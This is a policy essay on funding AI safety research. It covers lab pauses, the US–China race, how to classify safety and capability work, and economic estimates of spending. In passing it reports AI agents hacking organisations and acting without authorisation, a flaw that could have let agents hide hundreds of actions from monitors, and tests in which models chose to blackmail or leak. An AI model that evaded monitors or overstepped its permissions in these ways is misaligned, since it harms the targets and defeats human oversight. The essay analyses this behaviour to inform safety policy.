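Outsiders could confirm only part of this. In October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

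The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of safety work influencing a release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI held back a better product because of how it behaved, which would not be expected if labs were simply racing to release.

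Anthropic's pause on 30 November came 11 days after its shares began trading. The company postponed early training of its next model from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the extra six weeks were a precaution and not a response to a particular danger. In early December, it was too soon to know what the reassigned staff would achieve.

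These decisions show that a leading lab can stop for a few weeks despite competition, but not that it could stop for a year. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the loss from a delay that short may be small, especially when several rivals are dealing with similar accidents. A lab also has other reasons to stop after its agents have attacked someone, including lawsuits and angry politicians.

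The pauses are even weaker evidence about alignment research. Much of the work was computer security, such as isolating networks and removing unnecessary permissions. Monitoring protects the company but doesn't necessarily help it learn how to train a better-behaved model. A pause can also interrupt safety research, because alignment experiments may run on the same clusters as everything else. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to secure environments first, presumably to limit such interruptions.

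None of the announcements gives the number of staff moved or the amount of compute reassigned. If Anthropic keeps publishing how it divides its compute, the share for safety in early 2027 will be a much better test. A lasting rise from 6% would suggest that the incidents changed its priorities. If the share rose in December and fell back as soon as a competitor released a better model, that would be good evidence that competition squeezes safety research.

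### Handing the lead to China

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Many people who accept that American companies should be more careful still worry about the second race. They argue that if the United States made safety a priority, its labs would slow down, China's would not, and China would take the lead.

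The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, also wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A mathematical model from RAND suggests that countries will continue to have an incentive to accelerate, although RAND says the model leaves out some of the complexity of the present race.

The argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a research budget. The $100 million a year that the House draft proposed for CAISI is less than 0.04% of American private investment in AI in 2025. Spending it on alignment research would hardly slow anyone down, unless it drew away researchers the labs couldn't replace.

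Moving compute to safety research inside the labs would delay capability research more, but perhaps by less than people expect. In Gan's model of competing labs, if each lab raised its safety share from 5% to 15% and took all the extra compute from capability research, the 18-month period would grow to about 19.3 months by the paper's formula. The delay is short partly because compute keeps growing and partly because halving research compute does not halve the speed of research. If the labs took the compute from serving customers instead, capability research wouldn't slow.

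Whether the United States could accept such a delay depends on the size of its lead. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months is a judgment, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a lead of six months. A delay of 1.3 months would use up about a fifth of a six-month lead. The true loss would probably be smaller, because a country that learns from the leader also slows when the leader does.

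In that paper, the follower gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's discoveries. This figure follows from the assumed lead and the AI Futures Project's catch-up time of about a year, so it is not independent evidence. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Someone worried about China therefore has more reason to care about chips and stolen research than about the size of the safety budget.

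The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan finds that a monthly limit on risk, or a rule that labs may use only older models in their own research, can lower the danger from American AI but raise it for the world. Both rules delay the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up using a very capable but less safe system. Minimum compute shares spread the delay over the whole period. This finding is a serious objection to the AI Futures Project's preference for a legal maximum on risk, at least while China is still racing.

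There is little public evidence about China's safety research. The government's "AI Plus" plan has no budget for it, and the Future of Life Institute's low grades for Chinese labs may partly reflect secrecy. This evidence doesn't justify claiming that Chinese labs do no safety research, or hoping that they would match an American increase.

Even if Chinese labs did very little safety research, this would be an odd reason for the United States to do less. A loss of control over a Chinese system could harm Americans. Published American research on how to prevent it might help Chinese developers, and in this case the United States would benefit if they used it.

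### Losing the lead through an accident or distrust

Some critics question whether the race is real or worth winning. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the competition with China is a race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish country. Countries and companies behave as if they were in a race, but that does not prove that winning would benefit them.

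Project Syndicate's *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning that winning the AI race matters little if nobody can contain what it produces. A race could also make such an accident more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would probably divert time and resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on the most important work.

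Smaller accidents also cause delays, so a country that spends too little on safety to protect its lead can lose part of that lead anyway. OpenAI's two training pauses took 25 days, about two thirds of the delay from tripling the safety share in Gan's model. The comparison is rough, since the pauses affected only some of OpenAI's work, and better alignment research might not have prevented a configuration error.

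The United States could lose its lead if customers and foreign governments distrusted its AI products and turned to safer ones. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose making safety an American advantage through a tax credit for safety research and incentives for consumers to buy secure products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

There is little sign so far that distrust costs labs money. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. Perhaps investors thought every lab had the same problem, or that Anthropic would handle it better than most. A much worse accident might change their minds, but the argument from distrust currently relies on that possibility.

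### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments did at least agree to a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials argued in July that such talks serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

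Before a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the United States and China. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Shared testing methods could help safety research in both countries, but none of these aims limits how fast either country develops AI or commits either to spend more on alignment.

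Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* studies a pause in which each country could cheat in secret. Both countries gain from the pause only if they can detect cheating in time to respond, and only if the burden of detecting it is one they are willing to accept. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheating country could catch up faster each month. In the main example, the trailing country's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 months over two years, and cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

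If both countries also did more safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost would prevent an agreement from the start. The exact durations depend on invented payoffs, but the results suggest that a government worried about China has a reason to fund both verification and alignment research. It can start both kinds of work before the two countries reach any agreement.

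## Whether alignment research can be separated from capability research

A government can reward alignment research, or require more of it, only if someone can decide which work counts. Suppose a country offers labs a 25% tax credit for alignment research. A lab spends $300 million on work that is clearly alignment, $2.7 billion on work that is clearly capability, and $1 billion on work that serves both, such as training a model to follow instructions. The credit is worth $75 million if the tax authority rejects the mixed work and $325 million if it accepts it, so the lab has good reason to hire lawyers to argue that the mixed work qualifies.

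A lab can meet a compute quota for alignment research by relabelling capability work. A ring-fenced grant is slightly easier to police because an official can read each proposal, but the official has to decide before there are any results. Some plans for pacing AI development also depend on someone judging which research improves safety. IFP, for example, suggests that if automated AI research passed a danger threshold, governments should encourage companies to move resources into applications or into research that makes further automation safer.

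Even tracking progress requires some sorting of research into capability and safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capability more than safety, and they propose metrics to fill the gap. Labs' own labels, like those Anthropic used for its compute, are a start, but they are best-effort judgments.

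### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human preferences, is the best-known safety project that also made AI more useful. Paul Christiano started work on it at OpenAI in 2017. He thought it was the simplest plausible way to align an AI, and that researchers needed to get it working before they could make much progress on harder problems. At first he considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more persuasive.

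Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI the same year and later started a larger team to apply the method to language models. That team finished its first project in 2019, and its successors developed the method until OpenAI could use it in products. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later, according to a UBS study quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, an essay by Christiano.

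Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF against people who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because a model that imitated good example conversations would be nearly as useful. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models would make powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

One critic replied that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded more because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation. But he said he could probably accept the critic's estimate of a 2–5% increase in investment, which was based on total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023. He estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

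They couldn't settle how much of this was due to RLHF, because nobody had run a clean experiment. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people rated highly, and had used RLHF to train its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the older model. But OpenAI might also have changed the training data, in which case neither comparison would isolate the effect of RLHF.

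The doubts about RLHF are now mainly about safety. Christiano warns about models that cheat, and Irving warns about the limits of human judgment. If they are right, RLHF has brought companies a lasting commercial benefit and a safety benefit that may fade as models improve. An official classifying the project in 2017 could hardly have known either.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure what counts as safety instead of arguing about it. They define "safetywashing" as presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. If a bigger model scores higher on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable, a lab can claim progress without doing any safety research.

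The study took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. The study then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

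| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
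| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table correlate with capability as closely as many capability tests do. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied have this problem.

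Small differences in a test's design can greatly change how closely its scores track capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that the text answers and others that it leaves open. The correlation with capability is 0.77 for the first kind and −0.37 for the second. The Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence is justified, is the model's calibration error plus a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.96, but the correlation for calibration error alone is only 0.20.

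These correlations are much better evidence about benchmarks than about research projects. Suppose a team finds a way for a non-expert to catch a model's mistakes in chemistry, and tests it with hard science questions. More capable models score better on those questions, but the team's method could still help people supervise any given model. Ren and colleagues are more critical, and say that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged capability work. Their analysis leaves out transparency research, which includes interpretability, because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

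### Results on newer models

More recent studies agree that some safety scores largely reflect capability, but the relationship depends heavily on the test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

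Refusal was an exception. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, so a lab could raise its refusal score by making its model less useful. Surprisingly, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two tests shared a scoring format was a better predictor of whether they ranked models similarly than whether they shared a subject.

Greater capability does not seem to make models behave well under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested 27 models by pressing them to contradict what they believed. Models trained with more compute were more factually accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −0.60 between compute and honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, a widely used measure of general ability.

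The newest models fit this pattern in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score by a wide margin, but it was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), however, found that agents better at following instructions generally behaved more safely in long tasks, particularly among proprietary models. But the companies that make those models may also do more safety training, so the result doesn't show that capability alone was responsible. The comparison also leaves out tasks the agents failed to carry out.

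Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much the choice of models can affect the correlation between capability and good behaviour. They placed models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation was −0.44 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025. It was 0.07 among 19 models added later, but the difference could be due to chance.

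Models with similar capability sometimes behaved very differently in these tests. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 did so 19% of the time. The experiment can't show why, but the size of the gap is a good reason to doubt that safety is simply a by-product of capability.

### What follows if safety work raises capability

Safety research that also improves capability can do without a subsidy only if the lab's gain is larger than the cost, though some people say it needs none because labs will want the extra capability. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $15 million to the public. If it also earns the lab $12 million, the lab should do it anyway, and a grant would change nothing. If it earns the lab only $4 million, the lab won't do it without at least $6 million of support.

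Others worry that alignment research will bring dangerous systems sooner. This is a good reason not to fund a project only if it speeds up AI by more than a little and the lost time matters more than the safety gained. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. A project that brings dangerous systems forward by two weeks would then raise that chance by about 0.4 points. It would still be worthwhile if its results lowered the chance by one point, but not if they lowered it by only 0.2 points.

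Christiano's general argument against this worry is that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed AI up, so their accidental contribution should be small. That is reasonable on average, but it doesn't cover the occasional project that becomes the basis of a very popular product. He also argued that companies would have developed RLHF sooner or later. A critic replied that if so, his own work had made no difference to safety either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter a lot, which is true of the harm as well as the benefit.

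A government that fears losing its lead might welcome the overlap between safety and capability research. Suppose a lab moves 10% of its research compute from capability to safety, and each unit of safety work advances capability 30% as much as ordinary capability work does. The loss to capability research is then equivalent to 7% of the lab's research compute, not 10%. Gan similarly finds that spillovers change how burdensome a compute rule is. But the same spillover is a disadvantage to a government that wants compute moved to safety in order to slow AI down.

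All of this depends on whether the policy changes what the lab does. If a lab would have done the same research at the same time without a grant, the grant affects safety only through what the lab does with the money it saves.

### Purpose, effect and what a lab would do anyway

An official could classify a project by its stated purpose, by its measured effect, or by whether a lab would do it without support. Each method is useful for a different kind of policy.

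| Test | When an official can apply it | How a lab can exploit it | Policy it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Before the work starts | Describe product work as safety | Research grants |
| Measured effect | After there are results | Choose a flattering benchmark | Limits on capability research |
| Whether a lab would do it anyway | Before or after, with difficulty | Claim that it needs the money | Tax credits and other subsidies |

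A project's stated purpose is the easiest test to apply and the easiest to abuse. Ren and colleagues describe how work by safety teams can count as safety research by default, and how researchers may emphasise safety to please grantmakers. A funder can make abuse harder by asking each applicant to name a specific failure the project might prevent and explain how anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. But a project can have a sincere safety purpose and still have large commercial effects, as with RLHF, which would probably have passed such a test in 2017.

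To measure a project's effect, researchers should test the same model's safety and capability before and after applying the new method. This avoids the main problem *Safetywashing* describes, because the improvement can't come from using a bigger model. The test is less useful for basic research, which may have no measurable effect for years. It also can't be the only rule for funding, because genuine alignment research often produces methods that don't work.

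Whether a lab would do the work anyway is the most important question for a subsidy and the hardest to answer. The lab knows its own plans best and has an obvious reason to say it needs help. Officials can check whether labs already do similar work without public money, and they can limit a tax credit to spending above the previous year's level. But this limit may not help much in a fast-growing industry. A lab that already planned to double its safety budget from $200 million to $400 million could claim credit for the extra $200 million it would have spent anyway.

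### An interpretability project

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) studies activation steering, a way to change a model's behavior by altering its internal activations. Researchers find a pattern in those activations that goes with a trait, such as honesty, and strengthen it while the model writes. Three versions of the technique raised the share of honest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

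The project easily passes the test of purpose, since it aims to make a model behave better. It also does well on measured effect, because the researchers compared the same model with and without steering, and MASK measures honesty separately from knowledge. An auditor should still test the model's mathematics and programming with steering on. If those scores also rose sharply, the project would belong in a mixed category. Honesty improved less on questions about statistics, so the method may not help equally everywhere.

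It is harder to say whether a lab would do this work without support. Customers want honest models, but they can't penalize a lab for lies they don't detect. A university group proposing such a project would have a good case for a grant, but a lab asking for a tax credit should have to show that it was doing more than it had already planned.

The classification might also change later. If the researchers discovered why the model made mistakes and used that knowledge to train a more capable model, the new project would be capability research even though it grew out of interpretability. Funders should therefore classify each stage of the work rather than permanently label a whole team.

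### An agent-monitoring project

A lab might also want to improve the monitor that checks its coding agents, like the one OpenAI already uses. The purpose is again safety, but the effect is harder to measure. R-Judge, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues studied, seems suitable because it tests whether a model can judge from a record of an agent's actions whether they were safe.

R-Judge's official score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A monitor that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. A lab could therefore report a respectable score for a monitor that was useless in practice.

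Averaging a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records solves this problem, but the average correlates at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A lab could therefore get a better monitor just by using a more capable model. To find out what the safety research had added, an auditor would need to compare the old and new monitoring methods on the same model.

A lab that trusts its monitor for AI agents can let more of them work with less human supervision, and some of those agents will be doing capability research. The monitor might therefore speed up AI development considerably without improving any model's benchmark scores.

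A lab would probably pay for most of the work of monitoring its own agents. OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor their internal agents. Sam Altman called the attack by OpenAI's agents "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. A public subsidy for a lab's own monitor would mostly replace private money. There is a better case for paying outsiders to publish tests of whether agents can hide their actions from monitors, because every lab could use the results.

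The cost of running a monitor should be counted separately from research, since screening thousands of agents every day is a security expense. A lab could fairly count the cost of developing a new monitoring method towards a safety research quota, but not the cost of the chips that run the finished monitor.

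## How much it would be worth spending on safety research

Economists have tried to work out how much it would be worth spending on safety research by comparing its cost with the harm it might prevent. Some of their estimates are thousands of times what the United States gives CAISI, but they depend heavily on how large the risk is and how much spending would reduce it, and nobody has measured either.

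### The price of a life

US government agencies value an American life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same value to the risk from AI. At that price, eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next 20 years, this comes to $5,000 per person a year, or about 6% of GDP. The calculation counts only people alive now, so it doesn't depend on how much future generations matter.

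Jones points out that people have paid a similar price before. Covid-19 killed, by his rough measure, about 0.3% of the people it infected or threatened, and Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit it. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

Money probably can't remove the whole risk from AI. Jones therefore uses a formula that allows for how well the spending works:

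s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the size of the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v ($10 million divided by about $56,000). Multiplying them gives 0.018, so he concludes it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP.

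Jones also has a fuller model, in which the danger comes at the end of ten years. In the baseline, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. When Jones draws the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best spending level averages above 8% of GDP. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

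These results look too high for the inputs, at least in the March 2025 draft, because they compare the value of a life with one year's consumption even though the spending lasts ten years. In the simple formula, 1% more spending lowers a 1% risk by one in a million, which is worth $10 per person. Spending is therefore worth increasing until another 1% costs $10 per person, which happens when the total is $1,000 per person. That is 1.8% of one year's consumption, but spread over ten years it is $100 a year, or 0.18%.

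The fuller model has the same problem. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values a life at $7.5 million by the end of the decade, when people have fewer years left, so the benefit is $18,750 per person, much less than the $85,000 cost.

Spending 1% of GDP a year could still be justified if the risk is higher. Under the simple formula, a 5% risk would justify spending about 0.9% of GDP a year for ten years, and a 10% risk about 1.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

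Spending $100 per person would cost the US about $34 billion a year, 3,400 times CAISI's maximum funding for 2026. One percent of GDP would be roughly $290 billion, about as much as all US private investment in AI in 2025. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

### Paying for certain safety

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates the most that people would give up to eliminate the risk of AI killing everyone. Its model assumes a planner who wants what is best for humanity and expects AI to become better than people at every economically valuable task. If this AI takes over important decisions and its goals are good for humanity, the economy might grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If its goals are wrong, everyone dies.

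The planner in their payment calculations values consumption logarithmically, so each doubling adds the same amount to well-being. For a risk of immediate extinction, the calculation then reduces to a short formula:

w = 1 − e^(−p × V), where V = ln C + g/r

The share of consumption worth giving up every year, forever, to avoid a risk depends on the size of the risk, the growth rate, the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and today's consumption relative to the minimum a person needs to survive. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, Growiec and Prettner report that avoiding a 10% risk is worth 87.5% of consumption. By the same formula, avoiding a 1% risk is worth about 19%.

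Their best-known figure is that avoiding even very small risks is worth at least 10% of consumption a year. This is for avoiding both a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. The amount worth paying ranges from 12% to 98% of consumption, depending on the growth and discount rates, and is 25% at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

A 1% chance of losing something worth $1,000 is worth $10 to avoid. In this model, the future is worth so much more than one year's consumption that the planner would pay 10% every year to avoid a 1% risk of losing it.

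The value of that future depends on how far today's consumption is assumed to exceed the minimum needed to survive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that this ratio, C, is about 47,000. The figure looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would mean that a person could survive on one dollar a year. If the ratio were 50 instead, avoiding a 1% risk of immediate extinction would be worth 13% of consumption rather than 19%. In the least favourable case for growth and discounting, the payment would fall from about 11% to 5%.

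The same choice has an even larger effect on whether the planner would build such an AI at all. Growiec and Prettner prefer to assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than in the logarithmic case. Well-being then has a ceiling, and someone with 47,000 times the minimum has already reached 99.5% of it. Faster growth has almost nothing left to offer, so the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. With 50 times the minimum, the limit would be about 9%. (In the logarithmic case it is 45%.)

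Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world colossally underinvests in safety and alignment research. They calculate the most that perfect safety could be worth, but no available programme provides perfect safety. In their own model, a programme that cost 10% of consumption and reduced a 1% risk only to 0.99% would be worth far less than it cost. The planner in the model could also avoid the danger without any research, by not building the AI.

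The alignment they have in mind is also more demanding than the kind most labs work on. They mean AI whose goals fit the long-term flourishing of humanity and that can correct those goals as people learn more. Practical alignment research on today's models might contribute to this, but a government can't assume that funding such research will be enough to achieve it.

### Breaking even on $10 billion

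Break-even analysis is a way to work out how much good a programme of a given size would have to do to cover its cost, without having to find the ideal budget. RAND has used it for a $10 billion national programme. The figures below are illustrative and use Jones's value of a life.

If a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme has to save 1,000 American lives on average to break even. The United States has about 340 million people, so the programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them by about three in a million. If the risk is 1%, the programme has to remove about 1/3,400 of it. If the risk is 0.01%, it has to remove about 3%. If the risk is below three in a million, no programme this expensive can break even by preventing such a catastrophe.

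Three in a million seems easy to achieve, and this is a weakness of the test, because a funder could claim an effect that small for almost any project. No later evidence could contradict the claim, so the test is more useful for rejecting proposals than for approving them.

Under the baseline in Jones's fuller model, the $10 billion programme would not break even. If spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of a 1% risk, $10 billion removes only about 1.2 in a million, less than half the reduction needed. But a sensible funder would start with the most promising projects, so the first $10 billion should achieve more per dollar than the average of the first $29 trillion. The programme would break even if it were about two and a half times as effective per dollar as Jones assumes. That seems plausible, though there is no direct evidence for it.

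Preventing smaller disasters could also justify the cost of safety research. Suppose there is a serious chance that AI agents will cause an accident costing $100 billion. A programme that lowered this chance by 10 percentage points would be worth $10 billion, even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. This benefit is easier to check, because insurers and governments can count accidents.

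If labs cut their own safety spending by $5 billion in response, the research the programme added would have to be twice as effective to cover the cost.

### Dividing a lab's compute

Gan measures how much safety reduces service to customers, rather than its cost in dollars. The lab in his model again starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

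Half of the learning happens without any compute set aside for it, for example when the lab studies models that are already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute:

Speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

At the starting share of 5% of compute for safety, the lab's learning speed is 1. Doubling the share to 10% raises the speed to only 1.21, and a share of 20% raises it to 1.5. To learn twice as fast, the lab would have to put 45% of its compute into safety, as much as all its customers had.

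Extra safety compute still reduces the danger substantially in the model, because knowledge accumulates. After 18 months, a 5% share has reduced the danger at that point to about 21% of what it would otherwise be, and a steady share of 14.8% has reduced it to about 12%.

Devoting a steady share of compute to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, and using more of that compute early lowers it to 51%. In the best early-weighted plan that takes compute from serving customers, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and lowers the share to 5% by the time its AI is halfway to the endpoint. Both the steady and early-weighted plans reduce the service customers receive by 11.5%, equivalent to about two months of average service.

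The early-loaded plan lowers a starting probability of 25% to 14%, and one of 10% to about 5%. It therefore removes about half of any small risk, but this pattern comes from the assumptions, not from any observation of safety research.

Gan takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75% to 40%. He acknowledges that this choice makes the research productive. For the 25% case, he assumes that the same pause would lower the probability to 10%.

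He also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the best human experts, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. In a variant where the danger continues, a steady plan with the same cost to customers leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. So the model gives some guidance on how to divide compute if its assumptions are right, but it is not evidence that safety research could halve the real risk.

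### Customers or capability research

Extra compute for safety can come from customers, which reduces the service they get, or from capability research, which delays better models. In the baseline with a 14.8% safety share, each percentage point moved from capability research to safety delays the endpoint by about three days.

Moving compute from capability research to safety research delays each new level of capability, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before it arrives. The delay also means spending longer at each level, which adds some risk. The first effect is larger in the baseline, so a unit of compute moved to safety research reduces the danger about 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from serving customers.

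But the delay can also hurt customers more. Once AI reaches the endpoint, the lab in the model no longer needs capability research and can give the freed compute to customers. If they can use all of it at once, they lose a lot by waiting, so taking safety compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research. The reverse is true if they can't use any of it. The dividing line in the baseline is a customer share of 63.5% after the endpoint.

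The answer changes if the lab starts with a larger share of its compute in capability research, because taking one percentage point from a large share slows development less. Above a starting share of 64%, capability research is the cheaper source of compute for safety even if customers can use all the freed compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 is for purposes other than serving paying customers, though not all of that is research. Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. Estimates of the share OpenAI spent on research and development are above 64% for 2024, at about three quarters of compute spending, and below it for 2025, at about half.

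A bigger safety programme also strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research, because customers lose more with each successive cut to their own compute. Once they have given up about 30% of their service, a further cut to their compute loses more value than a cut to capability research, even in the baseline where customers can use all the compute that capability research frees.

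These comparisons depend on how much customers value the last unit of service, which Gan assumes rather than estimates. If extra service loses its value faster than he assumes, labs should cut capability research sooner.

Capability spillover matters more to a regulator than uncertainty about how well safety research works. Spillover lowers the cost of a compute rule, so a regulator who knew about it could justify requiring more safety research.

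In Gan's tests of constant rules, learning whether there is spillover would remove the regulator's largest avoidable risk, 5.9 percentage points, while learning whether safety research is productive would not reduce it. The comparison assumes the regulator can learn either fact perfectly and for free, but it is still a good argument for measuring how safety projects affect capability before setting a large compute quota.

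### Where the risk figures come from

The risk figures in all these calculations are judgments, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Growiec and Prettner list expert figures ranging from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to more than 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with a group of "superforecasters" at 0.38%.

The experts aren't all estimating the same risk, either. Some mean human extinction and others a permanent loss of control that people might survive. Some estimates cover the next decade, and others the whole century. Jones's 1% is a risk of death, so using Gan's 75% in Jones's formula would value a loss of control as if it killed everyone.

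Breaking the risk into stages makes the judgments easier to discuss. Growiec and Prettner multiply the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over and that its goals are wrong. They then add the chance that its goals are right at first but go wrong later. If every stage has a probability of 50%, the total is about 19%. But they made up the stage probabilities because they knew of no expert estimates.

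The table shows how much the answer depends on the risk figure. The second column is the share of the risk that a $10 billion programme must remove to break even. The third uses Jones's simple formula with the cost spread over ten years. The fourth uses Growiec and Prettner's logarithmic case, with their value of C, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

| Risk of extinction | Share of the risk $10 billion must remove | Yearly spending justified, from Jones | Yearly payment for perfect safety, from Growiec and Prettner |
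|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.02% of consumption | 2% of consumption |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.18% | 19% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 1.8% | 87.5% |

In each row, the figure in the last column is about 50 to 100 times the one before it. Most of that gap reflects the difference between buying perfect safety and buying research that might help a little, so two economists who agree about the risk could still recommend very different budgets.

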